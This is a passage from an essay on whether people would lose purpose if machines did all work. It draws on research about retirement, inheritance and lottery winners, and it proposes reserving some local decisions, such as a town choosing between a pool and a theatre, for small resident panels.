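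People evidently get something from work besides money, but it may not depend on the work having real consequences. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. The difference was that nobody expected them to have one anymore. If much of the misery of unemployment comes from falling short of what others expect, that misery might fade in a society where machines did everyone's work.

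Retirement doesn't generally seem to deprive people of purpose either. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021), by Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans, found that Americans' sense of purpose rose after they retired, especially among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked.

Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, warned that large inheritances deaden the talents and energies of those who receive them. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993). Single people who inherited more than $150,000 were about four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who inherited less than $25,000. These heirs may have left for something they found more worthwhile, though, and sudden wealth doesn't usually seem to make people miserable. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*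 (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives many years later.

Most people can probably do without paid work if they have enough money and nobody looks down on them. This is encouraging for Danaher, but retired people and heirs have given up much less than they would under full handover. They still look after grandchildren, manage their savings, sit on committees and vote. The residents of the American nursing home who did better when they had a plant to look after may be closer to people living under full handover, but they were still responsible for keeping something alive.

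### Which decisions could people reserve?

If games and private projects satisfy these needs, people who want to limit delegation will need other arguments, such as the danger of machines with the wrong goals. They may also find it hard to interest anyone, because a man who spends his days on chess and gardening has little reason to ask who runs the power stations. He may be living very well, but that doesn't protect him if the machines or their owners later stop treating him well.

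If people need real stakes, a society has a reason to reserve some decisions for them. Good candidates are decisions where the people who choose also live with the result, and where the right answer depends partly on what they want. Surgery would be a poor place to start, because patients would get worse care so that surgeons could have a sense of purpose. A town might instead let residents choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. A machine could estimate the costs and predict how each would be used, but that would not give it a better claim than the residents to decide what kind of town they should live in. The town could also survive a poor choice, whereas a company that insisted on having people set its prices might not.

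Each person's part in a decision has to be large enough to notice. Suppose every other voter is equally likely to choose the pool or the theatre. On a panel of 11 residents, one member's vote decides the outcome about 25% of the time. In a vote of 10,001 residents, it does so about 0.8% of the time. Small panels drawn by lot, like juries, would therefore give their members much more influence. But a town of 10,001 people would need 910 such decisions for everyone to serve once, so panels could supplement people's private decisions but could hardly replace them.

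The town would also have to let people make mistakes. If a machine repaired every bad choice, the panel would be like the person whose AI tops up her earnings to a million dollars. Hiding the repairs wouldn't help because, as Yudkowsky points out, people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. But if nobody repairs the mistakes, the town may end up with an empty theatre, and its residents may well ask why a machine wasn't allowed to choose.

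Kaczynski would have rejected this arrangement. He thought that people whose opportunities come from society are still on its leash, and he said this even of the freedom to live in the wild, which he had used himself. As Moen observes, no industrial society could meet that standard. A narrower objection is more reasonable. If machines made nearly all the other decisions, they or their owners could abolish the panels, or leave them only choices that nobody cared about. To keep even a modest set of real decisions, residents would therefore have to keep some of the largest ones too. They would need the power to say which decisions are reserved, and enough control over the courts and the budget to enforce it.
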